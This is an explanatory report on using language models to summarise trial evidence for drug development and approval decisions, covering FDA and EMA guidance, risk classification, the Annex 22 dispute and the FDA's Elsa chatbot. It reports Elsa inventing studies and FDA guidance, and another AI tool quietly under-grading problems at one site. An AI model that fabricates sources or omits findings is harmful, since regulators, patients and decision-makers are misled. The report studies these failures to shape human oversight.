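# Language Models That Summarise Evidence for Drug Approval Decisions: Human Authority and Audit Trails

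## Who decides about a drug, and where a language model enters

In drug development, an evidence summary condenses trial data, study reports and earlier reviews for someone who must decide what happens to a drug. People have long written these summaries themselves, but drug companies and medicines regulators now also use language models, computer programs that generate text, to draft all or part of them. Both the companies and the regulators say that a human makes the final decision. To judge that claim, one has to know who makes each decision and what material that person has when making it.

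### The decisions

The sponsor is the company or institution that runs a drug's trials and applies for its approval. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application* (1987), which sets the US rules for testing unapproved drugs in people, defines a sponsor as whoever "takes responsibility for and initiates a clinical investigation". That can be a university or government agency as well as a drug company.

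Testing in people usually has three phases. In phase 1, generally 20 to 80 people take the drug so researchers can learn how the body handles it and which side effects appear as the dose increases. Phase 2 tests the drug in up to several hundred patients with the disease, to look for evidence that it works and to identify common short-term risks. Phase 3 enrols several hundred to several thousand people, enough to weigh benefit against risk. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) estimates in *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, that about 70% of drugs in phase 1 move on to phase 2, and about 33% of those in phase 2 move on to phase 3. So of a hundred drugs that enter human testing, roughly 23 reach phase 3.

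A clinical-stage decision is a decision to let a drug enter human trials, move to the next phase or go on sale. Sponsors and regulators each make some of these decisions.

Before the first trial of a drug in people, a US sponsor sends the FDA an investigational new drug application, or IND. It contains the animal data, manufacturing information, the protocol (the written plan of the trial) and any earlier human research. A team that includes a medical officer, a statistician, a pharmacologist and a chemist has 30 days to review it. The FDA does not have to approve the application explicitly. According to FDA's *IND Application Procedures*, it goes into effect 30 days after the agency receives it unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, an order that delays or stops the trial. Holds are rare, and the grounds for one include unreasonable risk to participants and too little information about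 the risks.

The sponsor first decides whether to move a drug from phase 2 to phase 3. It may drop a promising drug for commercial reasons that no regulator sees. To continue, it submits the new protocol to the FDA as an amendment to the existing IND, with a short description of how it differs from earlier protocols. Under FDA's *IND Application Reporting*, the new study may begin once the sponsor has submitted the protocol and an institutional review board, the ethics committee responsible for the study, has approved it. The sponsor does not have to wait another 30 days, and it must ask for the FDA's comments if it wants them.

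In phases 2 and 3, the FDA's reviewers assess safety, the scientific quality of the trial and how likely it is to produce data good enough for approval. They can also halt a trial that is unsafe or whose protocol is clearly deficient in design, a power described in an old FDA handbook page, *Phase 3 Clinical Studies*. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, the regulator generally has to authorise each new trial before the first patient enrols.

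A drug needs the regulator's active approval before it can be sold. In the US, the sponsor files a marketing application and the FDA grants or refuses it. For most novel medicines in the EU, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) gives a scientific opinion and the European Commission makes the legal decision. In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) decides.

The amount of evidence behind drug approvals has changed. In its guide, the FDA still tells developers that they need adequate data from two large controlled trials. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, catalogued 6,763 studies linked to the novel drugs that the agency approved from 2016 to 2024, and found that from 2017 the most common number of studies per approval was one, though the average can be much higher. By December 2026, a guest columnist in Clinical Supply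 Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* was advising companies on how to plan drug supplies under the FDA's "one-trial approval standard". A mistake in summarising a trial matters more when an approval depends on that trial alone, because there are no results from a second trial that might expose the mistake.

Each of these decisions should have a named decision-maker, the person who holds the legal or delegated power to decide and whose name is on the decision. Final authority is the power to accept, change or reject what a model produced, together with responsibility for the result. A named decision-maker can be responsible for the result yet have little means of rejecting what the model produced, as when an executive signs after an hour with a ten-page summary and has no practical way to open the underlying files.

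### From a blood sample to a signature

When a nurse draws a patient's blood in a drug trial, a laboratory measures the sample and the result enters the trial database as a single value in that patient's record. Statisticians turn thousands of such values into tables that show, for example, how many patients on the drug and how many on placebo had a result above the normal range. Medical writers turn the tables into a clinical study report, which describes how the trial ran and what it found. For a marketing application, the sponsor condenses the findings from all its trials. The regulator's reviewers then write their own assessment, and the person who makes the decision may read mainly that assessment.

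| Layer | What it holds | Who prepares it | What a language model can draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient data | Individual measurements and events | Trial sites and laboratories | Nothing; these are the original records |
| Tables | Counts, averages, comparisons | The sponsor's statisticians | Captions, or code that a statistician checks |
| Study report | A full account of one trial | The sponsor's medical writers | Results text, descriptions of single patients' cases |
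| Application summary | The findings of all trials together | The sponsor | A first draft of the whole text |
| Regulator's review | An assessment of the application | The agency's reviewers | Digests of the submission and of past decisions |
| Decision | Yes, no, or yes with conditions | The named decision-maker | A briefing note or the wording of a letter |

Each layer is shorter than the one before, and somebody has chosen what to drop. Three patients with an abnormal result are three records in the database, one line in a table and perhaps a sentence in the study report. In the application summary, they may be covered only by the phrase "generally well tolerated". Human writers also lose detail this way, so the fair comparison for a model's draft is a human draft with its own mistakes.

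A source document is the record that a statement in the summary is based on, such as a data table, a study report or an earlier review. Traceability is the ability to follow each statement back to the exact passage or data it came from. Which document counts as the source depends on the layer. An executive's briefing may be based on the study report, which is based on the tables. Every sentence of a briefing could therefore be accurately traced to a study report whose writers had already left out the three patients.

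Traceability means that a reader can find where a number came from. People sometimes confuse it with an audit trail, which is a protected, time-stamped log of who or what created, changed or approved a record. An inspector can use an audit trail to find out who changed the number and when.

### What a language model does

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Further training makes it good at following instructions such as "summarise this report for a physician". The summary draws partly on the documents that the user supplies and partly on patterns that the model learned in training, and the text does not show which parts came from which source. The strongest current models can also run searches and computer code,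 which helps a good deal with arithmetic, but they still write sentences by the same word-by-word process.

In retrieval-augmented generation, software fetches passages from a chosen document collection and the model writes from them. In a common version, the software cuts the documents into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. It converts the user's question in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar lists, and places them in the model's input along with the question. The model then drafts an answer, often citing a source passage for each sentence. A sponsor can limit the collection to the files of one trial, which keeps the answer closer to the evidence and gives a checker a defined set of files to check it against.

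The model can still produce a fabrication (usually called a hallucination), which is a statement or citation that no source supports. Sometimes it cites a study that does not exist. More often, it puts a real number in the wrong place, which is harder to spot. For example, it may attribute the placebo group's figure to the drug or report a week 12 result as a week 24 result.

A summary can also omit a fact that is in the sources and matters to the decision. Retrieval alone can cause this. Suppose a user asks for the main safety findings. The search easily finds pages that discuss safety in ordinary prose. An appendix line that reads "ALT 4.1 x ULN" means that a liver enzyme was at about four times the upper limit of normal, but it contains neither the word "safety" nor "liver", so the search may rank it too low. If it does, the model never receives the line and cannot report it.

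Fluent writing makes both faults hard to notice. Readers tend to take a smooth paragraph as a sign that its writer understood the material. This is a fair but imperfect guide with human writers, who often hedge or explain poorly when they have misread a table. A language model can state a wrong number as fluently as a right one. Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes readers even less likely to notice these faults.

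### Assisting, recommending and deciding

US law defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* uses the same wording. Congress had no reason to separate these functions in a general definition, but the differences between them are central to drug decisions.

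A model assists when it produces material for a person to use in making a judgement, such as a draft account of the side effects in a trial. It recommends when it proposes an answer, such as "the results support a move to phase 3". It decides when its output takes effect without any person acting on it.

These distinctions are hard to maintain in practice, for two reasons. First, a summary can influence a decision through what it leaves out. One that makes no recommendation but omits the liver findings can push an executive towards yes more effectively than an open recommendation would, because people are more likely to challenge a recommendation. Second, an application can take effect by default. If a regulator used a model to sort new INDs by how closely each needs reading, the model would officially only be assisting. But an IND goes into effect on day 30 if nobody gets to it, so putting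 one at the bottom of the pile would come close to deciding to let it proceed.

A model's "context of use" is the specific question it helps to answer and the role its output plays in answering it. Giving a committee only the model's draft is a more dangerous context of use than having a physician read the same draft beside the full tables.

People have long made recommendations on decisions that others take. Under FDA plans from June 2026 to speed up clinical development, and in the pilot programme that followed, outside research institutions help sponsors prepare applications for first trials in humans. The FDA wants these institutions to give expert recommendations on toxicology, clinical design and manufacturing. A sponsor can ask such an adviser for reasons and hold the adviser to them later. A language model can also give reasons when asked, but they are more generated text and may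 not describe how it produced its first answer.

Language models are entering a field that already used other kinds of AI. When the FDA drafted its guidance for industry, it drew on experience with over 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, a count that includes other kinds of AI as well as language models. The agency expects language models to widen the use of AI inside its drug centre, including among staff without technical training. FDA (2026) describes tools that already help its employees.

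In that last document the agency writes "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". It has done so in new public documents since 16 November 2026, because an executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to change the term. Older documents and quotations from statutes keep the old wording, and sponsors acquire no new duties (FDA, 2026). The legal definition is also the same. *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the US National Institutes of Health, reproduces it with "[Super]" in place of "Artificial". An FDA document can now use "super intelligence" for a small program that predicts a single laboratory value, although elsewhere "superintelligence" usually means a machine far more capable than any human.

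### An invented example

The following case is invented, and no real drug or company stands behind it.

A sponsor has finished a phase 2 trial with 240 patients, and the source documents run to 3,000 pages. A language model drafts an evidence summary that contains 200 statements that a reader can check against the sources. Four of them are wrong. The summary also omits three patients in the sources who had raised liver enzymes. A named executive must decide whether to go on to phase 3, and a regulator must then review the proposed trial.

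The summary scores well by the usual method, with 196 of its 200 statements correct (98%). But that method counts a wrong dose the same as a wrong number of hospitals, which would be harmless. Leaving out the three patients doesn't lower the score either, because only statements that appear in the summary are scored. A checker who compared every statement with its source and corrected all four errors would raise the score to 100%, but the summary would still omit the liver findings.

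Liver enzymes are proteins that leak into the blood when liver cells are damaged. A raised level may be harmless and pass by itself, or it may be the first sign that the drug injures the liver. Three cases in 240 patients (1.25%) are too few to tell which. At the same rate, a phase 3 trial with 3,000 patients would have about 37 cases. An executive who knew about the three omitted cases might still approve phase 3 but change its design, perhaps by adding regular liver tests, lowering the dose or excluding patients with existing liver disease.

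The regulator's review is a second chance to notice the three records, provided that the reviewers work from something other than the same summary. If the sponsor's staff paste the summary into the submission and a reviewer has another model condense it, it is possible that nobody involved has seen those records. In the United States, the trial may already be enrolling patients by the time a reviewer asks about the liver, because the sponsor needed only to submit the protocol and obtain the ethics board's approval.

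## Deciding whether a model may be used, and with what controls

Before a sponsor uses a language model to summarise trial documents, someone has to decide whether that use is acceptable and what checks it needs. Neither the FDA nor the EMA has issued detailed rules specifically for evidence summaries. The most complete procedure is in a draft FDA guidance from January 2025. The guidance is only advice and does not cover every summary, but a sponsor can use its method to classify any proposed use of a model.

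### The FDA's seven steps

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) describes how a sponsor can show that a model's output is credible enough for a particular context of use. The FDA uses "credibility" to mean evidence-based trust in the model's performance in that context. Evidence that a model describes side effects accurately therefore doesn't show that it can judge whether a drug should go on to phase 3.

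In step 1, the sponsor writes down the question of interest, the specific question, decision or concern the model will help with. In step 2, the sponsor defines the context of use, including whether people will have other evidence on the same question.

Step 3 is to assess the model risk, which is the possibility that the model's output leads to a wrong decision and so to harm. The FDA bases this on two ratings. Model influence is how much the model's output counts relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the result of a wrong decision would be, given how likely that result is. The sponsor rates the two separately, then combines them on a grid.

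The FDA illustrates this with two hypothetical drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed under inpatient monitoring for 24 hours after a dose. The sponsor now wants to use a model to predict which participants are at low risk and can go home. The prediction would be the only basis for that choice, so the model's influence is high. A participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from proper treatment, so the consequence of a wrong decision is also high. The model risk is therefore high.

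A model inspects images of every vial of Drug B to check that the vial holds the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch, which lowers the model's influence, so the model risk is medium.

In a footnote, the FDA tells sponsors to rate the consequence of a wrong decision without regard to how they use the model. Extra human checks can therefore lower the influence rating but not the consequence rating. A wrong decision to start phase 3 can expose thousands of patients to a harmful drug. If the FDA's Drug B example is a fair guide, a summary that informs this decision can't be rated below medium risk, no matter how many people check it.

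In step 4 the sponsor writes a plan for testing the model. The FDA would like to discuss this plan before the sponsor carries it out in step 5. In step 6 the sponsor reports the results and any departures from the plan. It submits this report or keeps it ready for an inspection, depending on what it agreed with the FDA. The higher the model risk, the stricter the pass marks should be and the more detail the FDA expects.

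The plan covers the model, the data behind it and the method of testing. The test data should be independent of the data used to build the model, and every performance figure should have a confidence interval. The intervals matter a good deal for summaries because a sponsor will have few past trials to test on. For example, if a sponsor tests a model on 20 past trials that each had a known safety problem, a model that misses 14% of such problems would still have about a 5% chance of mentioning all of them.

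For evidence summaries, the most useful advice in the plan is to test the human and the model as a team, which the FDA wants sponsors to do if the context of use includes a "human in the loop". A sponsor would have to give physicians drafts with known errors and omissions and count how many they find, rather than simply state that a physician will catch the mistakes.

Other parts fit language models less well. The FDA took its main concepts from an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices, and the people who build such models usually know what went into them. The FDA asks sponsors to specify the dataset behind any pre-trained model. A drug company that uses another developer's language model can rarely do this, because developers seldom disclose their training data in full. The company also can't be sure that a published trial it uses as a test case wasn't in that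 data. Its own confidential study reports are better test cases, provided nobody has posted them online.

In step 7 the sponsor decides whether the model is good enough for its intended use. If it isn't, the FDA says the sponsor can bring in other evidence so that the decision depends less on the model, test more rigorously or add development data, add controls, try a different kind of model, or reject or revise the context of use. For a summary, the easiest remedy is often to bring in other evidence, because the tables already exist and somebody only has to give them to the reader.

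A model can also change after it passes. The FDA discusses this mainly for manufacturing, where a model may stay in use for years, but the same problem arises when a vendor updates a language model between summaries. The sponsor would then be relying on test results for a version it no longer uses.

### When drafting affects the results

The FDA guidance covers models that produce information or data to support regulatory decisions about safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes uses for "operational efficiencies", such as "drafting/writing a regulatory submission", but only if they do not affect patient safety, drug quality or "the reliability of results from a nonclinical or clinical study". An evidence summary that affects any of these is therefore not excluded, even if it is used to draft a submission.

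The FDA doesn't explain when drafting begins to affect the reliability of results. If "results" means only the measurements and the statistical analysis, it almost never does, because a badly written paragraph changes neither. The sponsor also submits the tables, so a reviewer can check them. This argument is reasonable for a marketing application, where the FDA receives the underlying data and employs statisticians to reanalyse it. It is much weaker for an executive who receives only a ten-page summary.

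A more workable test is whether the model does something that used to require scientific judgement. The use is outside the guidance if the model corrects grammar or turns one row of a finished table into a sentence. It is inside if the model produces data, for example by counting patients, converting units, or treating "ALT increased" and "abnormal liver test" as the same side effect. Choosing which findings to mention is harder to classify. In the invented example, the model leaves out the three patients with raised liver enzymes. The trial database is still reliable, but the reported result is wrong for anyone who reads only the summary, because they will believe that the trial found no liver problem.

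Patient safety is a separate condition, so the argument does not depend entirely on the meaning of "results". If phase 3 starts without regular liver tests because the summary omitted those patients, the drafting has affected patient safety.

Some decisions inside a company are also hard to classify. The FDA's definition of regulatory decision-making covers its own decisions and what sponsors do to comply with its rules, such as submitting an IND. Dropping a drug for commercial reasons falls outside that definition. Approving phase 3 arguably falls within it, because the company then sends the FDA a new protocol under the IND, even though the agency may never see the internal briefing. The FDA encourages sponsors who are unsure about the scope to ask early. They can also work through steps 1 to 3 for every proposed summary, since those steps require no testing.

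The guidance was still a draft in late October 2026. FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, which covers January to 20 October 2026, doesn't include a final version. It does include the final text of M15, a related international guidance on using mathematical models in drug development, which the FDA issued on 3 June. FDA's *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026) also lists a planned document on AI in drug manufacturing. *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that in July the agency added another, on checking AI-based software in manufacturing and clinical investigations.

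Sponsors should probably not wait for these. Tala Fakhouri, the FDA drug centre's named contact for the 2025 draft, has since joined the research company Parexel. She told PharmaVoice in July 2026 that even the fastest guidance would probably take a year, which is "very slow" in the age of AI. The FDA's policy on how sponsors use AI had not changed by then, despite a change in the agency's leadership.

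### What the European documents add

In January 2026 the EMA and the FDA jointly published ten principles, each a sentence or two long. EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) applies them to technologies "used to generate or analyse evidence", with no exception for drafting. A model that chooses which trial findings a decision-maker will read is analysing evidence in any ordinary sense.

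Six of the ten principles apply directly to summaries. Principles 2 (a risk-based approach) and 4 (a clear context of use) match the FDA's early steps. Under principle 6, developers and users should document data sources, processing steps and analytical decisions so that others can trace and verify them. For a summary made by retrieval-augmented generation, that would mean recording both the passages the software retrieved and the text it generated.

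Principle 8 extends performance testing to the complete system, "including human-AI interactions", so both agencies now support testing the reader along with the model. Principle 9 calls for scheduled monitoring and periodic re-evaluation. Under Principle 10, users should get plain information about what the technology is for, how well it performs and where it fails, so an executive should know that a model drafted the summary, which files it worked from and how often it missed important findings in tests. Principle 10 is probably the easiest of the six to satisfy, since one paragraph at the top of the summary would be enough.

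The principles are too general to settle whether a particular summary is acceptable. In February 2026, drug industry associations asked European regulators for templates, checklists and examples, and for a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable uses of generative AI in submissions. They also asked when to disclose such use. According to EMA (2026), the regulators answered that they had no current position on these points. The regulators also warned that very detailed rules might not be feasible because so much depends on context, and said that sponsors and applicants are ultimately responsible for compliance.

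An older EMA document, the reflection paper on AI in the life cycle of medicines, is more specific about language models. The agency published it on 30 September 2024 after more than 1,300 comments on the draft, according to Pink Sheet's *EMA Finalizes AI In Medicines Paper After Reviewing 1,342 Comments*. The EMA distinguishes uses with high patient risk from uses with high regulatory impact. This distinction helps with summaries because software that is not used in patient care can still have a large effect on a regulator's decision.

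The reflection paper also covers text that a model drafts for product information, the official documents that tell doctors and patients how to use a medicine. The EMA expects close human supervision of this drafting and wants companies to review the text for quality before they submit it. It warns that language models tend to produce plausible text that is wrong or incomplete. This warning is important because it covers omissions as well as errors. The passage is about product information, so applying it to evidence summaries is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

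More European guidance is coming. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting of EU medicines regulators, lists guidance on AI in clinical development, with a workshop planned for early 2027. It also lists an annex on computerised systems in clinical trials, with a mature draft due in late 2026. The proposed European Biotech Act would also have the EMA develop guidance on AI across the whole life of a medicine.

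### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law, but its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which generally don't include models that summarise evidence for drug decisions. A system can be high-risk in two ways. It can have a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or policing. It can also be a product covered by a law listed in Annex I, such as the law on medical devices, or a safety component of such a product. Neither annex lists summarising trial data for a drug decision, however much harm a bad summary could do. A model like the one for Drug A, which predicts which patients need monitoring, could be high-risk if it counts as a medical device.

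The high-risk rules are also some way off. They were due in August 2026 for Annex III systems and August 2027 for Annex I products, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. *EMA AI Observatory 2025* (2026), by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. At their June 2026 meeting, the EMA and national regulators asked Commission staff to work out what the Omnibus means for medicines law.

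Systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development are also exempt. Some drug companies' custom-built tools may qualify, but the word "solely" makes it harder to exempt a general-purpose chatbot that the same company also uses for contracts and emails.

Under the Act's transparency duties, an organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility. A confidential briefing for an executive is not published, so the duty does not apply. It might apply to a regulator's public assessment report, though a regulator that reviews its reports properly would be exempt. The Commission published guidelines on these duties in July 2026. RAPS's *European Commission publishes guideline on transparency obligations under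 AI Act* describes them as not specific to healthcare products.

### Rules for US agencies' own models

The FDA wrote its draft guidance for industry. When its own reviewers use a model to condense a submission, the relevant rules come from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). In April 2025 the OMB issued memorandum M-25-21, which replaced a 2024 memorandum from the Biden administration. The new memorandum merged the old one's separate categories for AI that affected people's rights and AI that affected their safety into a single category, "high-impact AI".

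A use is high-impact when the model's output is a principal basis for a decision that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as people's rights, health or safety. For these uses, the agency must test the model before deploying it, write an impact assessment, train the staff who operate it, keep monitoring it, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. The OMB gave agencies a year to adopt these practices. An agency that can't comply must stop using the model this way unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

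Approving a drug has a significant effect on health, so the classification depends on whether the model's output is a "principal basis" for the decision. This test is close to the FDA's model influence, but has a yes-or-no answer. A digest that helps a reviewer find pages in a submission is not a principal basis for approval if the reviewer then reads those pages, but in practice it becomes one if the reviewer's assessment repeats the digest and the signing official reads only the assessment. An agency could classify its tool honestly at launch and find a year later that staff rely on it much more heavily.

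Somebody therefore has to revisit the classification. The FDA says an AI Council has overseen internal tools and policy inside its drug centre since 2024. But by July 2026 the commissioner, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer had all left, and Fakhouri told PharmaVoice that it was "unclear now" who led and governed AI across the agency.

### The dispute over Annex 22

European regulators have come closest to a ban on language models in the rules for making medicines. Draft Annex 22 would add a chapter on AI to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP). It covers manufacturing, not trial evidence, so it would not apply to a summary of a phase 2 trial even if regulators adopted it. But no other medicines rule has led regulators and companies to argue so directly about whether human checking can make a language model safe for a critical decision.

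EMA's inspectors wrote the draft with PIC/S, an international network of manufacturing inspectorates, while the FDA and the UK's MHRA observed. They put it out for consultation from July to October 2025. It covers models that are static (they do not keep learning during use) and deterministic (the same input always gives the same output). Under the draft, generative AI and language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications", those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Companies may use them for less critical work if qualified people take responsibility for checking the output.

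The best case for the bar is that testing a system justifies trusting it later only if it keeps behaving as it did in the test. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, argues that several features of language models make test results a poor basis for that trust. The user often can't inspect the training data and so can't prove that the test cases were new to the model. The model's explanations of its answers are unreliable. The probabilities it assigns to words don't measure whether a statement is true, so it has no dependable way to flag when it is likely to be wrong. And a vendor can change the model without telling the user.

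Drapeau nevertheless thinks it matters little whether the bar survives, because qualified people will have to answer for the model's output either way. Drug manufacturing already depends on people, who give different outputs for the same input, and on laboratory tests on living cells, whose results naturally vary. Manufacturers control this variation by setting limits in advance, qualifying staff for specific tasks and watching performance over time. On this view, a company should test a particular person with a particular version of a system on a particular task, and retest whenever any of these changes. Drapeau suggests checking whether reviewers can spot a made-up reference or an altered fact under realistic time pressure.

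At the February 2026 meeting, industry associations asked the EMA to relax its bar on language models in critical manufacturing uses, provided a company had a robust, risk-based framework around them. The EMA read the roughly 1,300 consultation comments as suggesting support for allowing such models. It then reopened the question at a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026.

According to *Good manufacturing practice*, its page on the workshop, EMA asked experts how reliably "guardrails", meaning technical limits and checks around a model, can catch fabricated data and wrong recommendations. It also asked how much human oversight a company still needs once guardrails are in place, what evidence would show that the guardrails work, and whether, for some critical decisions, no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.

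The presenters were not a neutral panel. In EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026), representatives of EFPIA, the European drug industry's trade association, lead three of the six sessions, including those on human oversight and on the limits of risk mitigation. Speakers from two professional bodies for drug manufacturing lead the other three. EFPIA was also among the associations at the February meeting. The EMA invited academics and regulators too, and its drafting group reviewed the contributions in a closed session the next day, so the industry's arguments were examined. Still, readers of the eventual workshop report should keep in mind who presented.

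The draft contains a possible compromise. Under clause 3.3, if a model only informs a human decision and the company has tested the model less, the company must monitor the operator's training and consistency as it would for any other manual process. Under clause 10.5, the company keeps records of this monitoring and may have to review every output for critical uses. The draft also includes a rule that the model should perform at least as well as the process it replaces. As Drapeau points out, few companies have measured how often their staff make mistakes, so most have no figure to compare with.

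Reviewing every output may still not be enough. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool graded the seriousness of manufacturing problems. Each grade looked reasonable, and the quality team approved it. When the company compared results across sites, it found that the tool had graded every problem at one site as low or medium, though some should have been graded high. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging, and the tool gave low grades when words such as "sterile" were missing.

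This is a single case from a consultant who sells compliance advice, but the mechanism is plausible and could easily apply to trial summaries. A model might regularly overlook findings that appear only as abbreviations, like the "ALT" line in an appendix. A physician who checks one summary would see nothing odd, but someone who compared 50 with their sources could notice the pattern.

The argument for requiring deterministic models is weaker for evidence summaries than it looks, because a deterministic model that misses the liver findings will miss them every time. A summary is also a fixed text that someone can check before anyone acts on it, unlike the stream of decisions from a system that inspects vials all day. The objections about unknown training data and silent updates still apply in full, since they affect whether past tests are evidence of how reliable the next summary will be.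 These points support strict testing of the model and its reviewers together more than they support a ban, with a large exception for any use in which nobody has time to check the summary.

The dispute continues. On 4 November 2026, Pharmaceutical Online reported that Annex 22 was still a consultation draft and still contained the bar on language models. In February, the EMA expected to publish a final version by the end of 2026, but its minutes from June give early 2027.

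### Classifying the three uses in the example

The sponsor in the invented example might use a model to search for precedents, draft the evidence summary, or recommend whether to proceed to phase 3. The FDA's grid gives a usable rating for each use, whether or not the guidance strictly applies.

The sponsor's wording of the question of interest can make the consequence of a wrong answer look lower than it is. For the search, the sponsor could write "Which earlier decisions involved similar drugs?", and a wrong answer to that sounds harmless. But the sponsor wants precedents to help it decide whether to give the drug to thousands more people, and a missed precedent can contribute to a wrong decision. The ratings below therefore use one question for all three: "Should this drug enter phase 3, and with what safety monitoring?"

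| Use of the model | Influence | Consequence | Model risk | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for precedents, alongside a manual search | Low | High | Medium | Staff open and read every decision they rely on |
| Draft the summary, read together with separate safety tables | Low | High | Medium | Statisticians produce the tables without the model |
| Draft the summary, read alone | High | High | High | Change the use, or test the model and its reviewers rigorously |
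| Recommend for or against phase 3 | High | High | High | Executives reach their own view first |

A search can fail without anyone noticing. If the FDA once halted a trial of a similar drug because of liver injury and the model doesn't find that case, the list of results will still look complete. The sponsor can test for this by asking the model for precedents that its staff already know about. It should also keep the manual search, because dropping it would increase the model's influence and therefore the risk.

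Drafting appears twice in the table because its rating depends on what the executive reads. An executive who reads only the summary cannot learn about the three patients, because the model left them out. An executive who also reads a one-page table of liver results taken directly from the trial database can see them. Drug B's medium rating also rests on a measurement that does not depend on the model. A physician who only proofreads the model's draft does not provide an independent check, because proofreading does not reveal what the draft omits.

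Asking the model for a recommendation is the least suitable of these uses. The FDA's exclusion for drafting doesn't cover it, because a recommendation is itself an answer to the safety question. Recommendations are also hard to test, since a sponsor has few past phase 3 decisions to compare them with and never learns what would have happened to the drugs it dropped. If executives still want one, they can write down their own decision and reasons before they open it, then use it to look for arguments they overlooked. That order somewhat reduces the model's influence, although a busy committee may soon start reading the recommendation first.

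## Summarising evidence inside a regulator

A regulator, like a sponsor, can use a language model to search past decisions, draft summaries or recommend what to do. The US, EU and UK agencies all reserve decisions for their staff, but differ in how much of what staff read may come from a model. The FDA gives its reviewers one general tool for searching, summarising, drafting and analysing data. The EMA's best-documented tool finds earlier documents, which assessors open and read themselves. The MHRA has described tools that flag possible problems for an assessor to examine.

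### Elsa at the FDA

The FDA launched Elsa, a chatbot for all its employees, on 2 June 2025. Tala Fakhouri, the former FDA official, told BioPharma Dive that it grew out of CDER GPT, which the agency's drug centre had developed. In its launch notice, the FDA described Elsa as a tool for reading, writing and summarising. Reviewers could ask it to compare drug labels, write code for databases, or summarise adverse events, which are medical problems that patients have while taking a drug, whether or not the drug caused them. The agency said it was already using Elsa to speed up reviews of trial protocols and pick out sites for inspection.

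Some of these tasks are easier to check than others. A reviewer can put two labels side by side and see whether Elsa compared them correctly. To check a summary of adverse events, the reviewer has to go back to the full list to see what Elsa left out. In the invented example, Elsa might find the three omitted patients if a reviewer gave it the complete laboratory results, but not if it had only the sponsor's summary.

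*FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that Elsa shows users notices describing it as an assistive tool and not a "decision maker". The notices also state that human experts must make all regulatory decisions and that users should verify Elsa's responses. Under these notices, employees remain answerable for whatever Elsa writes. They may not delegate decisions to Elsa, but the notices, as Al-Faruque reports them, don't bar staff from using it for any particular kind of draft.

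The commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, promoted the tool by saying that one scientific reviewer had told him a job that used to take two to three days now took six minutes. That is one person's account of one task, and six minutes can hardly include a full check of the result. This may not matter much for some jobs, such as finding a passage in a long file, which takes hours to find but seconds to confirm. A summary of a whole safety record can't be checked that quickly.

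Other staff gave mixed accounts. One reviewer told Al-Faruque that they had uploaded test reports, asked Elsa questions about them and found only two minor mistakes when they checked the answers. Two senior officials found that Elsa named the wrong FDA commissioner because its training data ended in April 2024. Out-of-date answers like this are a smaller problem for reviewers who supply the documents than for those who rely on the model's training data.

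The more serious complaints concerned fabrication. In July 2025, NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’* described Elsa's tendency to cite scientific studies that do not exist, which CNN had reported the week before. An FDA reviewer told the news site that Elsa had also invented FDA guidance, convincingly enough that colleagues went looking for it on the agency's network. When a letter to a drug company cited guidance, the reviewer no longer used Elsa to draft it. Another employee asked Elsa for a link to a passage of law they knew existed, and the link it gave was broken.

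A spokesperson for the health department, which oversees the FDA, did not dispute that Elsa could do this. "Anyone versed in large language models, knows that they inherently hallucinate," the spokesperson wrote to NOTUS, adding that the FDA had therefore introduced guardrails, disclaimers and training. This reply is reasonable if staff check every citation, and the colleagues who searched for the missing guidance did catch the mistake. But searching for a source to confirm that it exists would not expose a real study cited with the wrong result.

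These accounts all come from a handful of anonymous employees, so they show that Elsa made such mistakes but not how often. They also describe an early version, which ran on Anthropic's Claude. Athni reports in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* that the FDA has since moved Elsa to Google's Gemini. The praise and complaints from 2025 are therefore not good evidence about the tool that reviewers use now. The agency has to repeat its tests after such a change, just as a sponsor does.

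### From chatbot to agents

In December 2025 the FDA gave all employees access to agentic AI, systems that plan a task and carry out several steps on their own. The agency said these systems could help with tasks including pre-market reviews, checking reviews, inspections and monitoring drugs already on sale. Use was optional, and the agency said the systems had built-in guidelines that included human oversight. It also launched a two-month challenge for staff to build their own agents.

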